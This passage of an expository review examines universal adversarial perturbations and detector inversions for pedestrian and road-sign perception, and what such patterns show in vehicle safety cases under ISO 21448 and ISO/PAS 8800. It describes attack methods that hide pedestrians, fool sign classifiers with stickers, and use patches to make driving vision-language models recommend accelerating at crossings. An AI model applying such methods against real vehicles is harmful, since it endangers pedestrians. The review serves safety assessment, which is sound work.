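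The study also shows how a visualisation can add content. HOG does not explicitly record colour, yet one version of the method often coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned from other photographs which colours usually go with which edges. Someone looking only at the reconstruction might have concluded that the detector used green to recognise grass. Many different pictures also produce nearly the same features, and a reconstruction shows only one of them.

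Vondrick and colleagues also asked people to act as the detector. About 25 viewers judged each reconstruction, and the team compared their combined judgments with those of a standard HOG detector. Viewers did as well as the detector for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. The suggested reason for the worse result is that humans readily see people in abstract drawings. Viewers asked what a "pedestrian" pattern contains may therefore report a figure that isn't there. Mixing in patterns aimed at other classes, without telling the viewers, would show how often this happens.

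### Running a modern detector in reverse

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, extended this approach to neural networks. They choose a layout, such as a person at the left and a horse at the right, and search for an image in which the detector finds exactly those objects. Ordinary gradient methods fail because thresholds and duplicate removal are all-or-nothing steps through which no gradient passes. Cao and Johnson get round this by alternating between two updates:

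1. They take the detector's raw output before those steps and write a corrected version of it. The candidate box that best fits each wanted object gets the right class and position, any unwanted box that would survive becomes background, and everything else stays as it is.
2. They adjust the image slightly to bring the raw output closer to the corrected version, with penalties that keep the picture smooth.

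After 1,000 rounds, the images contained recognisable objects with details such as shoes, wheels and hooves. The method builds a whole image for one layout, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so these images are not universal perturbations. They are still a useful comparison because they come from detectors and include position.

Cao and Johnson then inverted the parts of Mask R-CNN's output separately. Images generated to match only the correct class showed pieces of objects without a clear overall structure, much like visualisations of classifiers. Images generated to match only the correct box showed blobs in the right places with a rough shape, such as a bird's body and beak. Attribution maps on real photographs similarly showed that classification depended mostly on local features such as animals' heads and hair, while box position depended on boundaries and corners. A detector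 can therefore use different features to classify and locate an object, and results from classifiers are more likely to apply to how it classifies objects than to how it locates them.

Object size also made a difference. When Cao and Johnson optimised a single anchor for one class, small objects had a clear overall shape and a suitable setting, such as cars on a road, while large objects broke up into disconnected parts and textures. To test this on real photographs, they repainted each object with a different texture and left its surroundings unchanged. Confidence in the correct class fell for objects of every size, most sharply for large ones, but the boxes stayed about as accurate.

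The repainting test comes much closer to measuring reliance than the generated images do, because it changes a feature of real objects. But repainting also adds a misleading texture, so part of the drop may come from that texture rather than from the loss of the original. Small objects also have little visible texture to lose, which could explain some of the difference between sizes. Blurring the texture instead of replacing it, by an amount scaled to the object's size, would reduce both problems.

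A detector can therefore rely on different features for the same class at different distances. A universal pattern that suppresses detection of nearby pedestrians by disturbing the texture of their clothes might have little effect on distant ones, whom the detector may recognise by outline and setting. An average over all pedestrians would conceal this difference, so researchers should report results separately by pedestrians' size in the image.

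### Objects that nobody asked for

The single-anchor images often also contained other objects, such as broccoli next to a carrot. Cao and Johnson made 1,000 images for each class from different random starting points and used the detector to count the extra objects. People appeared near more than 20 per cent of beds, but beds rarely appeared near people. Surfboards and boats tended to be below people, and umbrellas and birds above them.

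Cao and Johnson think it likely that detectors use this context to recognise objects, but the images show only that context appears when the optimiser raises a class score. Geirhos and colleagues' objection that a network may process synthetic images differently from photographs also applies here. Masking experiments by Petsiuk and colleagues independently support Cao and Johnson's view, since they found that detections of sinks depended partly on the tap above. Further support comes from an attack described by Nguyen and colleagues, which helps to hide an object by lowering object scores and raising background scores in the region around it.

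A pattern that covers the full image is harder to interpret because the detector may respond to context as well as to the object itself. For example, a pattern could produce a false pedestrian partly by adding faint traces of pavement or a bicycle, which a viewer looking for a human figure would overlook. Researchers could check this by applying the parts of the pattern inside and outside the false box separately and measuring how much each raises the detector's confidence.

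### Whether the different pictures agree

None of these papers compares a universal perturbation with an inversion of the same detector, so any comparison has to be indirect. Outlines appear in both the guided universal patterns and Cao and Johnson's images, but this may be due to the two methods' objectives. A guided pattern copies features from a photograph, and a full layout inversion optimizes for accurate boxes, which encourages clear boundaries. When Cao and Johnson optimized only for the class, which is closest to what researchers do with a classifier, the overall outline largely disappeared.

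Cao and Johnson also tested whether one detector recognises images made for another. The table gives average precision for 1,000 layouts. A score of 100 would mean the second detector found every object and drew an almost perfect box around each one.

| Image made for | Tested on RetinaNet | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (one-stage, with anchors) | 91.6 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
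| Faster R-CNN (two-stage, with anchors) | 74.6 | 94.8 | 75.1 |
| FCOS (one-stage, without anchors) | 56.2 | 54.6 | 95.3 |

The detectors evidently respond to many of the same features, but each also responds to details that don't affect the others. Images made for Faster R-CNN also work better on the other two detectors than images made for those two work on Faster R-CNN. A class-specific pattern from one detector is therefore only a rough guide to another, even when, as here, both have the same type of backbone and were trained on the same images.

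### Transformers and detectors that take text

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional detectors. DETR, the first of a newer family of transformer-based detectors, predicts a set of objects without anchors or non-maximum suppression. Its attention layers let every region of the image influence every other, so a pattern might affect the detection of a pedestrian from further away in the image than it would in a convolutional detector.

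*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) finds that ordinary attacks work on DETR and that attention gives no extra protection. Perturbations transferred well between variants of DETR but only to a limited extent to Faster R-CNN. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) similarly reports that most attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. Its method disrupts the attention of the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, using faint perturbations that transfer between DETR and a related detector, DINO. These transfer results give some reason to expect convolutional and transformer detectors to be sensitive to different patterns, though an attack on attention may interfere with how a detector combines features without indicating which features identify a pedestrian.

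Open-vocabulary detectors differ in another way, because the user names the objects to look for. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes one of them, Grounding DINO, in which one network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and the detector uses the text to choose which parts of the image to examine. It classifies each region by how well the region matches the words. A perturbation could therefore succeed by disturbing this match, so a pattern computed with the prompt "pedestrian" may not work with "person" or "woman crossing the road". If it works with all three, it is less likely to depend on the wording.

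No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the main classifier tests (cut-up patterns, retraining and projection) on either kind of detector. To adapt the retraining test, researchers could perturb empty scenes so that a detector reports pedestrians, label the false boxes as real, and train a new detector on the result. If that detector found real pedestrians more often than one trained with the same boxes but unrelated perturbations, the original perturbations would have to contain information about what pedestrians look like.

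## What tests on road scenes have shown

Since 2017, researchers have tested fixed patterns on street photographs, traffic signs, video of a road junction and simulated driving. Most wanted to know how badly a pattern could disrupt a vision system, so few included the controls needed to show which features the system uses. Their results can still help identify those features, especially when the pattern has visible structure or is far from the object the system misreads.

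### Structures that resemble the imposed scene

The earliest of these tests concerned semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. A segmentation network must work out where things are, so it resembles a detector more than an image classifier does, though it draws no boxes. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 44 cities, with 2,975 for training and 500 for validation. They attacked FCN-8s, a convolutional network they had trained to sort pixels into 19 classes.

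In one of their attacks, the pattern has to make the network output the same street scene whatever photograph it receives. The team chose one label map from Cityscapes as the scene to impose. They then searched for the pattern δ that minimises, on average over the training photographs,

J = (1/n) Σᵢ L( f(x + δ)ᵢ, tᵢ )

Here n is the number of pixels, f(x + δ)ᵢ is the network's output at pixel i, tᵢ is the label imposed there, and L is the cross-entropy loss. In effect, this is a targeted universal perturbation with a separate target class at every pixel. It wasn't obvious beforehand that one existed, because the network labels each pixel from a large area around it. These areas overlap, so a change that moves the output at one pixel toward its target label may move a neighboring pixel's output away from its own.

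In the other attack, the pattern has to make the network relabel every pedestrian without changing the rest of its output. The table gives the results of both attacks on the validation photographs.

| Largest change per pixel value | Scene imposed: pixels with the imposed label | Pedestrians removed: pedestrian pixels hidden | Pedestrians removed: other pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
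| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Some pixels would match the imposed scene even without the perturbation, because most street photographs have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Metzen and colleagues do not report the match rate for unperturbed photographs, so the 60.9 per cent is hard to interpret, though coincidence is very unlikely to explain the 91 per cent.

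At a budget of 20, people can see the imposed scene in the pattern without magnifying it. The texture changes with the class, and the pattern is mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the map has buildings or fences. Given the pattern alone, the network produced an output that closely resembled the imposed map.

The researchers chose where the buildings would stand, so the layout of the pattern is not evidence of what the network has learned. But they supplied only labels, and the loss had no term for edges and no comparison with a photograph of the imposed scene. The horizontal and vertical edges therefore most likely reflect what the network responds to as "building". In this respect the patterns are better evidence than the guided patterns of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, whose loss rewarded copying the internal features of a photograph.

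The layout could still have affected the texture, since the network may expect buildings at the sides of the frame. Imposing scrambled maps, with "building" at the bottom and "road" at the top, would show whether the edges follow the label or the position. Even if they followed the label, this would show only that the network responds to such edges. Testing whether it relies on them would require blurring them on real buildings and counting how many building pixels the network still labels correctly.

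Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits networks' tolerance to changes in contrast, which is a desirable property. A network would then treat a faint edge and a strong one as the same feature, as we would expect on Jetley's view. However, a network that ignored contrast would treat the edges in the pattern and those in the photograph equally, and the photograph should determine the output about half the time. Something else must therefore favour the pattern. Perhaps its edges are more regular than those of real façades, or it also contains less recognisable details that account for much of the effect.

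The pattern carried over to other photographs much better than to another network. On CamVid, another collection of street scenes, it still gave 78 per cent of pixels the imposed label. On PSPNet, a different segmentation network, it ruined the output without producing the imposed scene. The output's overlap with the correct labels, measured by IoU, fell from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent, but its overlap with the imposed scene was only 9.5 per cent. So the edges that FCN-8s labels as buildings do not depict buildings in a way that every competent network would recognise, and the same was true of AlexNet's sea lions.

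In later experiments on Cityscapes, Mummadi and colleagues found that an adversarially trained segmentation network withstood universal patterns about five times as large as an undefended one did, while losing at most 5 per cent in accuracy. The patterns that did fool it were plainly visible and showed the target scene more clearly than those that fooled the undefended network. This may mean that the defended network labels something as a building only when it looks more like a real one. But a pattern that large can simply cover one scene with another, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between defended and undefended classifiers.

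### Removing pedestrians and leaving the rest

The attack that hides pedestrians is closer to the failure that matters for a car. It is designed to make the network give each pedestrian pixel the label it originally gave the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, and keep its other labels unchanged. A person standing on the pavement, for example, would be labelled as pavement.

A pattern that hid pedestrians and left everything else untouched would have to act on something that distinguishes people from the rest of the street. The patterns made by Metzen and colleagues were less selective. Pedestrians cover a small part of most photographs, so the researchers weighted each pedestrian pixel 9,999 times as heavily as each other pixel. The resulting pattern hid 92 per cent of the pedestrian pixels and left the labels of 86 per cent of the other pixels unchanged. With equal weights, the figures were 41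 per cent and 96 per cent. If pedestrians cover 1 per cent of a photograph, the heavily weighted pattern changes the labels of about 15 other pixels for every pedestrian pixel it hides.

Perturbations computed for a single photograph removed pedestrians from the network's output and preserved the rest of the scene almost perfectly. A universal perturbation, which applies one fixed pattern to every image, was less selective. Part of its effect on pedestrians might therefore come from a general disturbance that happens to affect them strongly.

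In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) tested a universal pattern computed without any photographs or target class, by making the network's layers as active as possible. They added it to Cityscapes photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10, and ran ICNet, a fast segmentation network, on the results. In all four examples they show, pedestrians and cars vanished from the output, although the objective didn't refer to either. The rest of the output was also badly distorted.

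The disappearance of pedestrians is weak evidence that a pattern contains anything specific to pedestrians. A better measure is how much more often they disappear under that pattern than under an untargeted one that disturbs the rest of the scene equally. Neither paper makes that comparison, though it would be easy to add because both attacks use Cityscapes and the same budget.

Bär and colleagues also tried two ways to undo the damage. One replaced every patch of 5 by 5 pixels with the most similar one from a store of a million clean patches, and the other was a filter that averages pixels with similar surroundings. Against the universal pattern, the filter worked better on average than patch replacement, and combining them worked best. Both methods keep the large shapes in a photograph and discard faint local detail, which suggests that the pattern depended on such detail. The detail may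 still have been meaningful, because both methods would also degrade a faint outline.

A design decision also partly determined how the pedestrian-hiding pattern looks. Metzen and colleagues made it repeat in square tiles to stop the search from fitting quirks of the training photographs. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels but disturbed the rest of the scene more. Because the researchers imposed the repetition, it is not evidence that the network recognises people by texture.

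### Whether some road objects resist better

The classes that a universal pattern affects might reveal something about the features a detector relies on, even if nobody can recognise anything in the pattern. Teli and Oh compared five classes of road object in photographs from COCO. They used a simplified version of Universal Dense Object Suppression to compute a separate pattern for each class, which could change each pixel value by at most 10. Their detector was Faster R-CNN with a confidence threshold of 0.7. They kept only photographs in which it had found at least one object of the class before they added the pattern.

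They then varied either the size of the perturbation (its norm) or the number of epochs (passes through the photographs). They ranked the classes by image-level blind degree, which counts photographs with any detection left, and instance-level blind degree, which counts the detections left per photograph. The last column of the table compares each ranking with the number of training samples they list for each class: 64,115 for person, 12,251 for car, 6,127 for truck, 4,139 for traffic light and 1,734 for stop sign.

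| What they varied | Blind degree | Most to least resilient | Rank correlation with training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Image level | person, car, traffic light, truck, stop sign | 0.9 |
| Norm | Instance level | person, car, traffic light, truck, stop sign | 0.9 |
| Epochs | Image level | person, stop sign, car, traffic light, truck | 0.3 |
| Epochs | Instance level | person, car, traffic light, stop sign, truck | 0.7 |

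Teli and Oh give more weight to the norm because it determines how visible the pattern is. Ranking the five classes by norm gives nearly the same order as ranking them by number of training samples. Only traffic lights and trucks change places, so the Spearman rank correlation is 0.9. It isn't clear whether the samples are photographs or individual objects. Traffic lights often appear several at a time, so a count of objects might put them above trucks and make the two orders identical.

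The simplest explanation is that a detector gives higher and more stable confidence to classes it has seen more often. Five classes are too few to establish this. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 would match the training sample counts at least this well, so chance would produce this result about 4 per cent of the time. The correlation also falls to 0.3 in one of the rankings by epochs, where stop signs move from last place to second. If the ranking reflected a fixed property of how the detector recognises stop signs, it should not depend so heavily on which setting the researchers vary.

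The number of objects in each photograph could also explain much of the ranking. If a pattern hides each object 80 per cent of the time, independently and whatever its class, 20 per cent of photographs with one stop sign still have a detection, compared with 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 per cent of photographs with four people. The instance-level figure is 0.2 detections per photograph for stop signs and 0.8 for people. People therefore seem more resilient on both measures, even though each person is as easy to hide as each sign. Dividing the number of surviving detections by the number on clean photographs would give 20 per cent for both classes.

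Two other differences between the classes have little to do with resilience. A detector can mistake a truck for a car, and because each pattern aims only to remove detections of its own class, a truck relabelled as a car presumably counts as lost. None of the other four classes resembles people that closely. The photographs also came from the collection used to train the detector, and Teli and Oh describe no separate test set. The detector may be unusually confident on photographs it has already seen, especially for classes with many examples.

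A fairer comparison would train the detector on equal numbers of each class and test it on new photographs that contain one object each. If people still ranked first, one possible explanation would be that the detector can recognise a person by any of several features, so a pattern has to disrupt all of them. The ranking doesn't test this explanation, and Teli and Oh leave the reasons for it to future work. They also don't analyse what the patterns look like. Even a reliable ranking would measure only how easily the detector can be made to miss each class, which would fit almost any account of the features it uses.

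### On the object or beside it

Three recent studies place the pattern differently in relation to the object, which should help separate the object's own features from its surroundings. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) used a plain black or white rectangle on the face of US traffic signs. The same rectangle had to work at the same position on every sign. The study tested Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign on LISA-CNN, a small classifier that labels signs but doesn't have to find them.

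The most effective single black sticker was 40 by 50 per cent of the sign's dimensions. It made the classifier label all three signs "pedestrian crossing", with 86.9 per cent confidence for the stop sign, 65.4 for the yield sign and 88.4 for the merge sign. With the most effective white sticker, the classifier labelled the stop sign a speed limit with only 37.8 per cent confidence and still labelled the yield sign correctly.

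Since the sticker lies on the sign, it must act through the sign's own appearance, but it both hides part of the sign and adds a shape to it. Comparing colours helps to separate these two effects. At the size where a black sticker worked best, the average confidence in the wrong labels was 80.2 per cent for black and 22.9 per cent for white, each at its own best position. Both colours hide the same amount of the sign, so much of the black sticker's effect probably comes from the dark shape it adds. However, the best positions may hide different parts of the sign, and testing both colours at one position would settle this.

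Across the three signs and six combinations of one or two stickers, the classifier made 16 errors, and 15 of them were "pedestrian crossing". Etim and Szefer don't explain this pattern, because they observed only the classifier's outputs. Some of the errors might occur because a dark sticker resembles the figure on a crossing sign, but two white stickers also produced this label on the stop and merge signs. "Pedestrian crossing" may instead be a dominant class, the label this network tends to give when its input is disrupted. Putting stickers at random positions on many signs would show how often the label appears when the positions aren't chosen for their effect. Etim and Szefer chose their positions by testing them on the same three pictures, so the results don't show that a position would work on another sign.

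In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) computed one pattern for each fixed-camera clip to suppress detections in all its frames. They tested Mask R-CNN on three sets of clips, including 15 from a road junction in Coldwater, Michigan. With the pattern added, the detector produced 19 boxes on the junction clips for every 100 it had produced on the clean versions. On PETS 2009, a set of surveillance clips of people walking, it produced 6 for every 100.

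These patterns are concentrated in the background because the objective encourages it. Any pattern is a sum of simple layers, each the product of a vertical profile and a horizontal one. The objective penalises the total strength of these layers, which favours broad, regular structure. A penalty that favours changing few pixels instead produced noise that trailed behind moving objects and spread across the street. As with Yang's face patches, the pattern's appearance depended on the objective.

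A pattern concentrated in the background does not necessarily make detections disappear by altering the background. Jacob and colleagues add the pattern to the whole frame, so it also covers a person who walks across the junction. They could test which part matters by applying the pattern only outside the boxes of the detected objects, then only inside them, and comparing how many boxes disappear, but they do not report such a test. Their method also assumes a fixed camera, so the pattern can be tailored to one particular background, which a moving car's camera would leave behind within seconds.

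A simplified version of the attack is more informative about features. It keeps only the strongest layer in each colour channel, yet it left the detector with only 42 of every 100 boxes at the junction and 45 on PETS 2009. A single layer can form stripes, a check or a rectangle, but it can't form the curved outline of a person or the slope of a windscreen. More than half of the boxes can therefore disappear even when nothing in the pattern resembles the missing objects. This agrees with the finding that a patch can suppress faces without looking like a face. It also means that if a suppressing pattern doesn't contain a recognisable person, that is no evidence that the detector ignores human shape.

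*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* separates object from pattern most clearly. It tests models that take camera images and answer in words. In a simulator, a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across. A visible patch fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter and never overlaps the pedestrian. At the decision point, ten metres from the crossing, the patch covers 5 to 7 per cent of the image's width. An attack succeeds on a frame if the model recommends the unsafe action, such as accelerating instead of braking. The table gives the success rates for three research models.

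| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The patch can't work by covering or distorting the pedestrian, so the effect must come from how the model combines different parts of the picture. The model may fail to register the pedestrian, or it may register the pedestrian but give more weight to the patch. Either is consistent with the attack's objective, which rewards answers close in meaning to a sentence telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. In a second scenario, a patch on a billboard made the models recommend turning right towards a concrete barrier, with success rates 1.3 to 3.4 points higher. The models could make this mistake without missing any object, which suggests that the patches may affect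 the recommendation more than the recognition of any particular object.

The study attributes the high transfer mainly to the vision encoder, which turns the image into features, and argues that models with similar encoders share more weaknesses. Its figures don't support the argument well. It defines the transfer rate as a patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was made for. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, this is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the study gives 0.85, the result of dividing by 84.4, the success on OmniDrive of the patch made for it. With the stated definition, the average transfer rate is 0.91 between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, whose encoders the study classes as different, and 0.86 between LeapVAD and Dolphins, whose encoders it classes as similar. The average is still higher for OmniDrive and LeapVAD if every rate is calculated by dividing by the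 new model's own score.

Three models are too few to settle what drives the transfer. Shared vulnerability also wouldn't identify a shared feature of pedestrians, because many different disturbances could lead to the same wrong recommendation. The comparison runs had no patch, and the study describes no run with an ordinary advertisement on the same panel, which would show how much of the effect needs an optimised pattern. The researchers also collected each model's description of the scene, so they could count how often the descriptions still mentioned the pedestrian in frames where the model recommended accelerating.

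## What weight such a pattern can bear in a safety argument

Before an automated vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer has to give regulators reasons to believe it is safe enough. Manufacturers increasingly do this with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as that the vehicle stops for pedestrians. Engineers break this into narrower claims about the camera, the detector and the brakes, and attach evidence to each. A class-specific pattern could be evidence for a claim about the detector.

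Such arguments have recently become more important. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they centre on a safety case and a safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal also requires tests in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, but a co-chair of the working group told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service. It therefore matters a lot whether each piece of evidence supports its claim.

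### What the standards ask of a detector

The older road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A pedestrian detector can miss someone without any such fault, because it has learned imperfectly. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022, or SOTIF) covers hazards of this kind.

ISO 21448 attributes such a hazard to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. A triggering condition is a condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception software, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the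 mistake. Developers have to look for such combinations, evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres.

A universal perturbation falls only partly within the scope of ISO 21448. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for them. No ordinary road scene adds the same faint pattern to every frame, so the pattern, as an attack, belongs in the security argument. But ISO 21448 does cover the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms, and a pattern can help to find them. The standard calls a limitation a "potential functional insufficiency" when nobody has yet established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A weakness known only from an optimised pattern belongs in this category. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for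 Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey, describes adversarial examples as a security risk and also devotes a section to SOTIF.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It gives principles for an assurance argument that each project has to construct for itself. It doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector must find or how developers should explain its decisions, because ISO considers detailed requirements impossible when applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast.

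The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists possible measures, including "verifying feature selection", saliency maps and interpretable latent features, which are internal representations that people can understand. The list is in an informative annex, so developers don't have to use any of these measures. Another annex gives an example argument with "assurance claim points", where the developer separately justifies an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. An argument that inferred "the detector relies on the shape of pedestrians" from "the pattern looks like a pedestrian" would need such a justification for that step.

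Both documents are due to change. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records that work on a companion technical report began on 2 June. A second edition of ISO 21448 had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July, according to ISO's project listing.

### A weakness, a wrong feature or the right features

A developer might use a class-specific pattern to support any of three claims about a pedestrian detector:

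- The detector has a weakness.
- The detector uses a wrong feature, such as the zebra crossing under a pedestrian's feet.
- The detector uses the right features.

One pattern can establish that a detector has a weakness. Suppose a faint pattern makes the detector miss pedestrians in 150 of 200 new photographs, while random noise of the same size does so in 4. The detector is sensitive to something it should ignore, whatever people see in the pattern. This result holds for the network, perturbation budget and confidence threshold that the developer tested. A detector with no known pattern may still be unsound, and pedestrians may still be at risk even though Teli and Oh found them harder to suppress than stop signs.

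The safety argument also needs a triggering condition that can occur on the road. Ordinary image distortions come closer to meeting this requirement than optimised patterns do. In his dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (University of Oldenburg, December 2025), Feifel shows a state-of-the-art detector missing the pedestrian directly in front of the car after he adds salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). He notes that twilight and motion blur can also change pixels enough to cause errors. A developer who has only an optimised pattern would still have to find a natural condition with the same effect. In Casper's searches, natural objects rarely reproduced the effect of a synthetic patch when the two classes were very different.

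A pattern can only suggest that the detector uses a wrong feature. Suppose the patterns that produce false pedestrians on empty roads contain broad parallel stripes. The detector may have learned to associate zebra crossings with pedestrians, since many people in its training photographs were probably standing on one. Someone who steps out between parked cars would lack this cue, so the pattern gives the developer a scenario to stage on a test track or look for in recorded drives. But the stripes might also work because they resemble legs, or because they disturb the network in a way unrelated to crossings. The developer needs removal and insertion tests on real images to decide between these explanations.

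Some invented numbers show how much a suggestion of this kind could be worth. Assume that one detector in ten relies too heavily on crossings. Assume also that stripes appear in the pattern for 60 per cent of those detectors and 5 per cent of the others. If stripes appear, the probability that the detector relies too heavily on crossings rises from 10 per cent to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57 per cent

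This is a good reason to run a test, but not to skip one. If no stripes appear, the probability falls to 4.5 per cent, but that is not enough to show that the detector uses the right features. Showing that would require ruling out every wrong feature, including shadows, kerbs, bicycles and others that nobody has listed. With 20 such features, independent of one another and each with the same probabilities as the crossings, the chance that the detector relies too heavily on at least one is 88 per cent before the search. After a search that finds none of them, it is still 60 per cent.

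A universal pattern can omit features that a detector relies on if most photographs already contain them. Nearly every photograph taken from a car contains road and sky, so a detector could depend heavily on seeing road beneath a pedestrian's feet without any road appearing in the pattern. Repeating the search from other starting points would not correct this, because all the runs use similar photographs.

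A head and legs in the pattern are evidence that the detector responds to those features, but not that it relies on them. Even a detector that does rely on heads and legs may not be safe, because it can fail when it is too dark to see them. The acceptance criterion concerns the resulting risk, whatever features the detector uses.

Evidence about features is still useful because no test covers every situation. If a detector finds every pedestrian in 3,000 independent encounters, a developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 under similar conditions, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The calculation doesn't apply to people under umbrellas if the test included none. Good evidence that the detector relies on legs would give some reason to expect it to find those people too, but a class-specific pattern alone is too weak to support that expectation.

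### From the network to the vehicle

In a vehicle, the camera reduces noise, adjusts contrast and may compress the image before the detector receives it, and these steps could weaken a faint pattern. A developer who adds the pattern directly to the detector's input skips these steps. This is a reasonable way to study the detector, but the resulting success rate doesn't measure how often the pattern would work in a car.

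Other sensors may detect a pedestrian whom the camera network misses. ISO 21448 distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with others. Suppose the camera network misses one pedestrian in 100 and the radar misses one in 20. Both miss the same person once in 2,000 encounters if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the radar fails whenever the camera does. A pattern computed for the camera network gives no information about which case is closer to the truth.

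The best evidence on how research attacks carry over to vehicles concerns traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025) reports what it describes as the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Attacks from academic research worked 100 per cent of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but this did not generalise to the other commercial systems and functions. Overall, success rates were lower than expected.

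Wang, Xie and colleagues think one major reason may be a common design they call spatial memorization, in which the system stores each sign it detects. To hide a sign, an attack has to keep working as the car approaches, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. An attack that makes a false sign appear can succeed by causing one brief error. The researchers conclude that hiding a sign is never easier than fabricating one in these systems, and that the two success rates can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. They also find that success rates measured on the recognition model alone can differ from those for the whole system by about 50 points.

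A short calculation shows how memory can produce differences of this size. Suppose an attack fools the detector in half of all frames, independently, and the system remembers a sign after detecting it once. Over five frames, an attack that hides the sign succeeds with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent. An attack that fabricates a sign succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 per cent. The difference is 93.8 points, and the 50 per cent success rate measured on the detector is wrong by 47 points for both attacks. (In practice an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the difference would usually be smaller.)

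A different rule for combining frames could instead make the attack better at hiding signs than at fabricating them. If the system reacts only after three consecutive detections, the same attack fabricates a sign in 25 per cent of cases and hides one in 75 per cent, although the detector and the features it responds to are unchanged. A pattern's success rate on the detector therefore doesn't measure how often a hazard would occur, because the same rate can lead to very different behaviour by the car.

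The study does not test faint universal patterns or pedestrians, and it measures whether attacks succeed, not which features the systems use. Memory probably helps less with pedestrians, since a sign stays put while a person may walk into the road a second later. The finding most likely to carry over is that results from research models do not reliably predict how a particular commercial system will respond. That system may be vulnerable to an attack that fails on most others, or resist one that works on every published model.

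Outside researchers usually don't know which network a manufacturer uses, so they compute patterns on public models. These patterns often disrupt other detectors, but Cao and Johnson's comparison suggests that the features they display carry over only in part. A manufacturer can compute patterns on its own network, but it will probably retrain that network during the vehicle's life, and a pattern computed before retraining is evidence about the old network. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both retraining and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, so a developer who includes patterns in the argument should expect to recompute them.

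### Detecting pedestrians through body parts

Feifel thinks developers can't currently make a safety argument for learned pedestrian detectors because they lack methods and metrics that provide verifiable evidence. He also objects to explaining a detector only after training. He proposes instead changing the network's design, training and loss so that its internal representation is interpretable from the start.

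His concept-based detector assigns each semantic concept, such as a body part, a vector in the latent space, which contains the network's internal representations. The training loss draws representations of the same concept together and pushes those of different concepts apart. When the detector finds a body part, a developer can check how closely the representation matches that part's vector. For example, if the vectors for head and leg were (1, 0) and (0, 1), a region represented by (0.98, 0.20) would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to "head" and 0.20 to "leg". A real network uses many more dimensions.

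This gives a safety argument more definite evidence than a magnified pattern does, because the developer chooses the concepts in advance and can check each detection against them, whereas people have to guess what a universal pattern depicts. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the similarities may also show which body parts it failed to detect. Feifel points out that people can't easily identify the reason for an error in an ordinary detector.

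Feifel reports that structuring the latent space improved generalisation. He trained a version of the detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and it adapted to real scenes. This also avoids the laborious task of labelling real photographs by hand. He argues that an evaluation should give more weight to someone crossing in front of the car than to someone on a distant bench. The blind degrees and average precision used to evaluate universal patterns do not weight people in this way.

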